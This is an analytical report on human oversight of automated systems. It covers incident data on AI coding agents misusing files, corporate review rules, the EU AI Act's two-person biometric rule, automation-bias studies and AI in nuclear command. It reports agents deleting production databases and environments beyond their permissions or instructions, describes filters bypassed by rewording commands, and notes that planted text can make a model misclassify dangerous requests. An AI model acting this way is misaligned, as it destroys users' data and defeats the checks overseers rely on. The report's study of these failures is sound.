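Four incidents that made the news are a poor guide to how such failures usually happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the software-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described flaws that had not yet caused harm or demonstrated attacks.

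Many reports had several causes. User review was inadequate in 105, including the 80 with automatic approval, while the model contributed to 168 and the software around it to 218.

Prompts would have prevented the harm in only about 11 of the 80 auto-approved cases if those users had caught harmful actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers did. The users might have been more careful with their own files, but people often switch prompts off because they are tired of approving actions.

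Instructions failed in 56 reports. The agent ignored them in 38, and in 28 they were lost when the session was condensed, as Yue's apparently were. Software filters often failed too. In 52 reports, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. For example, blocking the standard delete command doesn't stop an agent from deleting a file with a line of Python.

These counts can't show how often agents do damage, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a report. They also leave out most of the harm that users never noticed.

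### A second person for production changes

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. In March 2026, its retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

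Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, a human already stood between the agent and the live system but didn't prevent the incident, because the human believed the agent. In another statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the wiki explanation. It may have meant that its systems should have contained the damage regardless of why the engineer made the mistake.

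Accounts of the remedy also conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, planned to have more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, under which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. Amazon's denial and this report could both be true if the rule applies to all changes, not only AI-assisted ones.

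Amazon doesn't appear to have published figures on how the added review affected outages or the pace of releases. Even a fall in outages would be hard to interpret, because the reset followed an unusually bad week. If severe incidents occurred at random and averaged one a week, a week with four or more would happen about once a year by chance, and the following week would have one on average even without new reviews. Comparing the 335 systems with similar ones outside the reset would be a better test.

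The loss of speed is easier to foresee. Treadwell himself wrote of adding "controlled friction". If each reviewer takes two hours to respond, two reviews in sequence delay every change by four hours on average, including a repair that would end an outage. Exempting emergencies avoids this delay but gives hurried engineers a way around the rule.

A rule requiring human approval protects a system only if the system blocks unapproved changes. A second reviewer would probably have stopped Kiro, since deleting an environment is an obviously strange way to fix a minor bug. Kiro was already supposed to get two people's approval, but its permissions let it act without it. Reviewing code changes would not have saved PocketOS's database either, because the agent sent its command straight to Railway without submitting a change for review.

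Amazon's advice to its cloud customers is more selective. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that agents read data freely, get one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and go through stricter approval for deletions and payments. If nobody responds in time, the request should go to another reviewer or the system should take a safe default action, usually blocking the request.

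AWS also wants the final decision on which actions are risky to come from fixed rules, not a language model. An attacker could plant text that makes a model classify a dangerous request as harmless. Fixed rules can miss a command's effect, as filters did in the 52 reports, but they are more reliable when the service that holds the data enforces them. If Railway had required a confirmation for every volume deletion, and the agent couldn't supply it, the wording of the agent's command wouldn't have mattered.

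### Separate credentials

Replit responded to Lemkin's loss by automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also introduced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live code. An agent whose credentials give it access only to a test copy can't damage the live system, even if it badly misreads its task, and nobody has to approve its actions.

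This might have prevented an incident that Antipov (2026) reported that July in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data. Antipov called it a lesson in the consequences of unrestricted permissions.

Separate credentials take time to set up but cause no delay afterward as long as the agent stays within its limits. When the agent has a legitimate reason to change production, it must wait for someone to grant access or make the change. If nobody is available at two in the morning, the result could be an always failure. The separation also fails if someone leaves a more powerful credential where the agent can find it, as happened at PocketOS.

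### Deletion that people can undo

Railway's main remedy was to delay deletions made through its programming interface by 48 hours, as its website already did. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to review it, but Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of discovering it. With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have undone the deletion himself.

Delayed deletion is a timed veto with a long window. It is easier for the reviewer than prior approval because they can see the result before deciding whether to undo it, rather than having to predict what a command will do. In the 290-report study, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known. A delay would give these users time to act, but it might not help in the 10% of cases where users noticed later or the 8% where they didn't notice.

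The delay barely slows the agent, which can carry on working in the meantime. But the old data takes up storage until it is deleted, which matters if the agent was deleting it to free space. On the server whose disk will fill in four hours, marking old backups for deletion in 48 hours would not free space in time. A delay is also unsuitable when data must disappear quickly, for example because someone has published a password by mistake.

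Backups cover harm that people notice after the window closes, but restoring one erases all changes made since the backup. If a company backs up its database once a day, it loses an average of 12 hours of data when a failure happens at a random moment. The backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Among the study's reported cases where the researchers knew whether recovery was possible, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to recover from, and 31% were easy to fix.

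The researchers also built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documents. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, as when an installer overwrote a project's settings, but the user could still reject the changes.

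YoloFS also interrupted users less. On 112 routine tasks, users had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about as often. This count excludes the final review, when the user decides whether to keep the changes. A user who accepted everything without looking would have kept the damage in the three tasks where the agent missed it. The test projects with hidden damage also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than in a large project.

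YoloFS protects only files on the user's own computer. The two databases, the AWS environment and Yue's inbox were all on remote services, so those services would have had to provide their own way to undo changes.

Leaks of passwords, keys and similar data made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study. A leak can't be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before a program can open a file in a protected location. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

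## The European rule that two people confirm a biometric match

Amazon chose to require a second reviewer for changes to its most important systems, and it can drop the requirement at any time. The European Union has written a similar requirement into law. Its AI Act bars organizations from acting on certain face-recognition matches until two people have checked them. The rule does not apply until December 2027, so the evidence on how well it might work comes from experiments and from mistakes made elsewhere.

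### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as "high-risk", including many used in hiring, lending, policing and border control. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended text, makers must design these systems so that a person can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system well enough to notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly, and to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The overseer must be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system and leave it in a safe state.

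This amounts to an override, since the system can act while the overseer is looking at something else. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organization using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies what share of the system's errors an overseer should catch.

Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing a face, voice or walk with a database. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include surveillance cameras on a metro station's ceiling but exclude a gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. They also exclude a camera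 at a stadium entrance that checks for banned fans, because people knowingly step in front of it. If the final guidelines keep that example, a stadium could turn away a fan wrongly identified as banned without having two people confirm the match.

When the rule does apply, nobody may take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. If either doesn't answer, nobody may act on the match. The rule covers only matches, so nobody has to review the faces the system failed to recognize. It can prevent a never failure, such as accusing the wrong person, but it cannot help find someone the system missed.

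The Act's explanatory notes limit the burden of the rule. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, one of the two people can be the operator who ran the search, and an automatic log of the two checks may be enough. The article doesn't say whether the second person may see the first one's answer, or what happens if a third person disagrees. An organization that kept asking colleagues until two said yes would arguably satisfy the wording, but it would accept more wrong matches than one that required the first two people asked to agree.

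These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and the EU postponed the rules in a regulation published on July 24, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists December 2, 2027, as the start date for the category that includes remote biometric identification. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

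The amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* generally covers a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private company that installs cameras before the two-person rule takes effect could therefore avoid the rule as long as it doesn't significantly change the system's design.

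### The exception for police and borders

The two-person requirement applies to policing, migration, border control and asylum unless EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception covers the fields in which a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation.

The argument for the exception is that it lets police act faster. Suppose police are lawfully scanning a railway station for a man wanted for a stabbing, and the system matches a passenger whose train leaves in six minutes. The officer at the screen can compare the faces in two minutes, but a qualified colleague would take ten minutes to arrive. If both must confirm the match, the train will leave before anyone may act on it, which is an always failure if the passenger is the wanted man. The exception allows the officer to approve the stop alone, but stopping the wrong man would be a never failure.

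National laws could make the exception narrower. They could let one officer authorize a request for identity papers, which takes a few minutes and may clear up a mistake, but still require two people to confirm a match before an arrest that relies on it. A second reviewer on call by video, who could work for a different organization under Recital 73, would also shorten the delay.

Article 26 contains other safeguards for police searches of recorded footage, but they do little to catch a wrong match. To search for a particular suspect, police need authorization from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, and they may request it up to 48 hours late. If authorization is refused, police must stop the search and delete the data, but that does not undo what they have already done to the suspect. The European Commission's draft guidelines describe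 the authority's task as deciding whether the search is strictly necessary, which is a different question from whether the match is correct.

Police don't need this authorization for an "initial identification", in which they use footage of a crime to find out who a possible suspect is. But someone who merely resembles the offender first comes under suspicion at this stage. Article 26 forbids police to make a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely" on the output of such a system. How much this protects people depends on what a human must do for a decision to no longer be based solely on that output.

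### When a human decision counts as one

The EU had already restricted automated decisions in its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

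Article 22 covers only "solely" automated decisions, so companies could easily avoid it if one click by an employee counted as human involvement. In their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), the EU's data protection regulators said that an organization cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Similarly, under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, a maker cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a human to be involved.

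The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a subtler arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score but would not disclose how it weighted the factors, and said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

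The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender couldn't explain SCHUFA's score. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, explains that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Having a person make the final decision therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22 if the score has in effect settled the outcome.

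This is a sensible way to find out where a decision is actually made, but a poor test of whether a reviewer is paying attention. A careful reviewer may agree nearly every time because the system is usually right, as with coding agents' permission prompts. Telling a careful loan officer from one who accepts scores without checking them would require looking at what each did when the score was wrong.

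The European Commission has proposed restructuring Article 22. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

### Whether overseers correct bad advice

Ben Green thinks that laws of this kind rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people generally can't do the oversight the policies require. As a result, the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works and submit that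 evidence to public review.

Some experiments support his first point strongly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82% to 46%.

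*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. The participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. They may not have been careless, since a recommendation to hire one man over one woman can look reasonable by itself. The bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations, which an overseer handling single cases never does.

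A third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This complicates the idea that people trust machines too much, though it doesn't mean participants would have caught bad advice from either source. It also suggests that warning officials about automation bias, as Article 14 in effect requires, may achieve little if their difficulty is judging any confident recommendation without better information.

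For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on research tasks. They concluded that to oversee a system effectively, people need to know what it can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and have the chance to intervene in time. They note that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it, and that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its users become complacent.

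On paper, Articles 14 and 26 provide for most of this. The clearest omission is time, which Passi and Singh want organizations to guarantee. An overseer could be trained, competent and authorized to reject a match, but still have 400 matches to check in a morning, which would take more than three hours at thirty seconds each. "Necessary support" might include a lighter workload, but the Act doesn't say so.

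Green's second point applies less well to the AI Act than to a law that relies on oversight alone. Article 14 describes human oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the evidence Green wants that the overseers themselves catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The radiologists in the mammography study would probably have passed a checklist that could confirm only that a stop button exists and that staff took a course.

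An organization could measure how often its reviewers miss false matches with fairly little effort, by mixing known false matches into their normal work and counting how many they reject. With 100 such tests, a measured miss rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish good reviewers from those who approve matches without checking them.

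### Two people looking at the same face

No published trial appears to have tested the two-person rule as Article 14 describes it. The nearest evidence is research on comparing unfamiliar faces, which people do badly. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White and colleagues had people look for a target's face among photos that software had selected from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, though specially trained examiners did 20 percentage points better. Daily experience alone may therefore not provide the "necessary competence" that Article 14 requires.

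Confirming a match is hard because the software searches a whole database for the closest resemblance, so its false matches are the strangers who look most like the person in the footage. Human reviewers are also most likely to mistake these strangers for that person, and two reviewers are most likely to make the same mistake.

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) found that the averaged ratings of several examiners were substantially more accurate than those of individuals. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners. But the researchers averaged ratings on a scale, whereas Article 14 requires two separate confirmations. The algorithm in the study also rated pairs of photos that the researchers had chosen. Under Article 14, reviewers see only pairs that the algorithm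 has already declared a match, so its result adds no information.

The value of a second check depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose a stadium searches its footage after a fight and gets 55 matches with a database of banned fans, 5 of them correct and 50 of them lookalikes. Each reviewer confirms 98% of the correct matches and makes mistakes independently of the other.

| Lookalikes each reviewer wrongly confirms | Checks required | Right people accused | Wrong people accused |
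|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | One | 4.9 | 10 |
| 20% | Two | 4.8 | 2 |
| 50% | One | 4.9 | 25 |
| 50% | Two | 4.8 | 12.5 |

With the better reviewers, the second check spares eight innocent people and loses almost none of the correct matches. With the weaker reviewers, it spares more, but most of the people accused at the stadium are still innocent. If the same lookalikes fool both reviewers, the second check spares fewer innocent people than the table shows.

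An American case shows how a second check can depend on the first. Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), in the New York Times, describes how police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. A state police examiner had run a picture from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which produced Williams's driving licence photo. The examiner warned in the report that this was only a lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives then showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had not seen the theft, only the same video, so her confirmation was a second opinion on one poor image. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. An alibi or phone location data would have been a much better check, because neither depends on his appearance.

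### What a named reviewer is good for

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth having, because someone then has to answer for the decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a remote identification system must be able to log the image or other data that led to a match, the database it searched and the identity of the people who verified the result. If a company wrongly accuses someone, that person could use the record, through a court or regulator, to find out who confirmed the match and what they looked at. The borrower in the SCHUFA case had no comparable way to trace the decision, because SCHUFA said it hadn't made it and the lender couldn't explain the score.

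Appeals also have an advantage over prior approval, because the person affected knows things that no reviewer does. Williams knew at once that he wasn't the man in the picture. If a reviewer confirms a wrong match, a clear record of the decision makes it easier for the person affected to get it corrected. Records can also show that a reviewer confirms everything, or that a database keeps producing false matches.

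The reply has limits, because an appeal protects people best when the action is reversible. It can overturn the refusal of a loan but can't undo a night in a cell. An appeal also depends on records that still exist. Article 26 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and logs kept only that long would have been deleted before police arrested Williams, about ten months after the face search. European police must also document each use in the case file, so the short minimum matters more for private companies.

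Naming a reviewer can also put the blame on the wrong person. Passi and Singh warn that overseers may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb responsibility for failures they had little power to prevent. If a company gives someone 400 matches to check in a morning and one of the errors leads to a false accusation, the log shows the reviewer's name but not that of the manager who set the quota. The log would show the manager's part too if it recorded how long each check took and how many the reviewer did that day, but Article 12's list of required entries includes neither.

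## Keeping nuclear decisions human as AI enters command systems

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so its rules on human oversight don't apply to nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed governments have separately promised that people will decide whether to use these weapons. Few of these promises are legally binding, and most leave open how much software may influence the information and options those people see.

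### What governments have promised

At a meeting in Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two countries had never agreed on this before, and China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan finds the agreement encouraging but points out that it is nonbinding. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons. An AI system could detect an attack, judge it genuine and draft the list of targets without violating the agreement, as long as a president then approved the strike.

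Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in a paper for a 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Drafting target options for a president surely informs that decision. But the paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes, and similar wording in a draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI is missing from the final version.

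U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording is softer than a requirement, and the section forbids no particular use of AI and sets no penalty. Taken literally, the human actions it protects come after the president has decided, when officers pass on the order and crews turn their keys.

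The section favours using AI in the stages before that decision. Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the provision, interprets it more broadly in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, as allowing AI in early warning itself.

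In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter rule in its draft defence act, which would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. By mid-October the House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's version had not moved past committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

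The broadest demand came in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution calls for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. Such resolutions aren't binding, and every state with nuclear weapons voted against this one or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The United States and Russia were among those that opposed it in committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

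China and the United States have made little visible progress since Lima. After Xi met President Donald Trump in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI without giving a timetable, and CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no similar announcement from the United States. In November, Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments find it easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons by themselves but have not formally renounced them.

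### AI in warning and planning

How far AI has entered nuclear operations depends on what counts as a nuclear operation. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. Six months later the head of US Strategic Command called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helped analyse vast amounts of data (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) think the Pentagon is giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the military is adopting AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. These accounts are compatible if AI mostly handles information that commanders use and has no part in the launch itself.

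The case for more automation is strongest in missile warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is a missile, so that fewer false tracks reach operators. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or flag readings that suggest a broken sensor. Catching equipment faults could be valuable because they have caused several false alarms. Engineers tried this in June 1980, when they added a program to catch the faulty chip's errors, but the program failed within days.

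A good filter for false alarms would make each remaining alarm more credible, but perhaps by less than people would assume. NORAD held about 100 conference calls a year about possible threats in 1979 and 1980. Suppose software removed 99% of such false alarms and never removed a real one, and suppose the chance of a real attack in any year was one in 10,000. Without the software, about one alarm in a million would be real. With it, officers would see about one alarm a year, and about one in 10,000 of those would be real. Each alarm would be a hundred times more likely to be real, but still almost certainly false. Officers who had heard that the software removes 99% of false alarms, and who hardly ever saw an alarm, might easily believe that one was almost certainly real.

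The filter could also discard a real attack, which would be an "always" failure. There has been no real attack to test it on, and an adversary who learned the filter's criteria could try to make missiles resemble the objects it ignores.

Agahi adds that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat. Even software that perfectly recognized the missiles in the Soviet exercise of March 1980 would not have shown whether they were an attack, because judging that depended on what else was happening between the United States and the Soviet Union.

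### How a human decision can become a formality

Suppose satellites report missiles rising from the sea. Software combines their data with radar readings and intelligence reports and gives the warning centre a single result, a 96% probability of attack. Another program ranks the possible responses, and an officer with one minute to brief the president describes the top two. The president picks one and crews turn their keys. Everyone has complied with the Lima statement and section 1638. But the president never heard that one radar that should have detected the missiles had detected nothing. The software gave this little weight because the radar had been unreliable all week.

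American officers recognized the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 through disagreements of this kind. Software that gave every command post the same consistent picture would remove those clues. The officers and the president could each approve the assessment in good faith, and their agreement would be as weak a check as that of Citibank's three approvers.

A ranked list also influences the president's choice, even though the president is formally free to ignore it. If the program scores only attacks, "wait for the radars" won't be on the list, and the president would have to think of that option unprompted.

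AI could give a president more time to decide or less. The American timetable allows seven minutes for detecting and assessing a launch. If software cut that to three, the president could have 16 minutes to decide instead of 12. But the military could use the four minutes saved to present more options. And once procedures depended on a three-minute assessment, nobody could complete one in time without the software. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams doubts that human control means much when people have to rely on AI just to keep up.

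Some of the filtering may take place far from nuclear command. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true", more than from AI with authority over weapons. An analyst might have a language model summarize reports of troop movements for an unrelated purpose. If another agency then quotes the summary, it could reach a president's briefing with no sign that a model wrote it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Doing this when they write the assessment would add almost no time in a crisis, but the label would show only that a model was involved, not whether it was wrong.

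Agahi cites a strike in a conventional war as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. In February 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, the strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets.

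Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that human launch authority will be meaningful only if cooperative agreements turn the political principle into operational safeguards. The history of false warnings suggests some possible safeguards. Warning officers could keep direct access to at least two kinds of sensor whose data no AI has combined or filtered. Briefers could be required to present the best evidence that no attack is under way and to include waiting among the options. Trainers could insert wrong AI assessments into drills and count how many officers reject them. The drills would also need convincing simulated attacks, because otherwise an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting every assessment.

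These safeguards would use some of the time they are meant to protect. If comparing the raw data takes two minutes, that is a large part of the time available to assess a missile from Russia, and perhaps too much for one fired from a submarine near the coast.

### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

A promise of human control means little to a government that expects an attack to kill the people in control. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they developed Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe as a precedent for semi-autonomous launch. The system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the top leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it.

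Perimeter automated the delegation and left the launch to a person. President Eisenhower's letters had relied on American commanders to recognize the conditions for using their authority. With Perimeter, a machine checked the conditions, and the operator had no authority until they were met. This protected better against a disloyal or panicky commander but made the transfer of authority depend on sensors and communication links.

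The operator's veto was of uncertain value. An operator cut off from the leadership might have had no independent way to check instruments that indicated nuclear explosions. Military discipline might also have led the operator to treat the transfer of authority as an order to launch. The operator might not have known whether refusing would prevent a catastrophic mistake or block the retaliation that Perimeter existed to guarantee.

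Perimeter may nevertheless have made a false warning less dangerous. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would have had less reason to launch on a doubtful report, so a system built for the "always" goal could also have served the "never" goal. But both of the system's conditions could have been falsely met at the same time, such as in a conventional attack on Soviet command posts that cut the links to the leadership and caused large explosions that the sensors might have registered as nuclear.

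Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own to deter an attack on Washington. Their worry is reasonable, because a missile from a nearby submarine would allow little warning. But automation is only one answer. The United States also has hard-to-find submarines, aircraft that can send launch commands, and the option of delegating authority to people.

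### Whether automation makes threats more effective

Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about automation as a tool of aggression. In their example, Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that come to Estonia's aid. NATO would normally have good reason to doubt the threat. Three of its members have nuclear weapons, so carrying out the threat would invite Russia's destruction and break a long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons. But if a computer were set to launch, no Russian leader would have to make that self-destructive choice during the crisis.

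Such a threat can succeed without being certain. Let q be the chance, in the eyes of a government, that an attack will follow if it intervenes. Let L be its loss from the attack and V the value it places on intervening. Backing down is the better choice when

q·L > V

If the loss is 1,000 times the value of intervening, the threat works once the government estimates that q is above 0.1%. Automation strengthens the threat by raising q.

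Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public, using the Estonian scenario. Respondents found the nuclear threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. These results are more persuasive than an ordinary opinion poll because some respondents hold political office. But the respondents were reacting to a description, while a real government would want proof that the system existed and worked. Russia could not easily show that the system had no hidden off switch. Cabinets also deliberate with allies and intelligence agencies, which might make them either more cautious or more defiant than survey respondents.

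The argument depends on removing the human veto. If a Russian officer could halt the launch, NATO could hope that the officer would, and q would fall. A state that automates its threat therefore gains credibility but accepts a higher risk of a never failure. The software would have to detect whether NATO had intervened, and it isn't obvious whether a medical convoy or an aircraft that strayed across the border should count. If it had a one-in-1,000 chance each day of falsely detecting an intervention, a 30-day crisis would carry about a 3% chance of nuclear war by mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems "incredibly dangerous" and fear that states may build them anyway.

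Shanahan thinks the risks of much faster nuclear decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. One of his reasons is that AI might learn to track submarines and mobile launchers, the forces most likely to survive a first strike. If a country feared losing those forces and knew that its rival had automated part of its launch process to guarantee retaliation, it would have more reason to strike first in a crisis.

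He also argues that machines cannot replicate human deductive reasoning, common sense or moral judgment. This objection is weaker, at least for deductive reasoning, because it depends on machines not improving. A more durable objection is that command posts running the same software would all make the same mistake at once, which human officers are less likely to do.

Scharre and Depp, who see both opportunities and risks in nuclear AI, regard China's agreement to the 2024 Lima statement as a valuable first step that leaves much work to do. Even this step matters for automated threats, because a state that had made such a public promise would break it by openly automating its launch decisions. Russia and North Korea were not part of the statement.

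### A numerical limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, think promises to keep a human in the loop create a false sense of security, because they don't guarantee any particular level of safety. They suggest that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million a year, and let each state decide how to meet it. They borrow the approach from reactor safety, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had by 1986 set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation.

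To check a design against the limit, analysts would draw an event tree. They would start with an error, such as an AI system that generates false threat data, and multiply its frequency by each safeguard's chance of failing to stop it. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the method works and where it can fail.

| Step | Safeguards fail independently | Operators rely on the same filtered data |
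|---|---|---|
| AI produces false attack data | Once in 10 years | Once in 10 years |
| Other systems fail to correct it | 1% | 1% |
| Operators fail to notice | 1% | 50% |
| Leaders order a launch | 1% | 1% |
| Accidental launches | One in 10 million years | One in 200,000 years |

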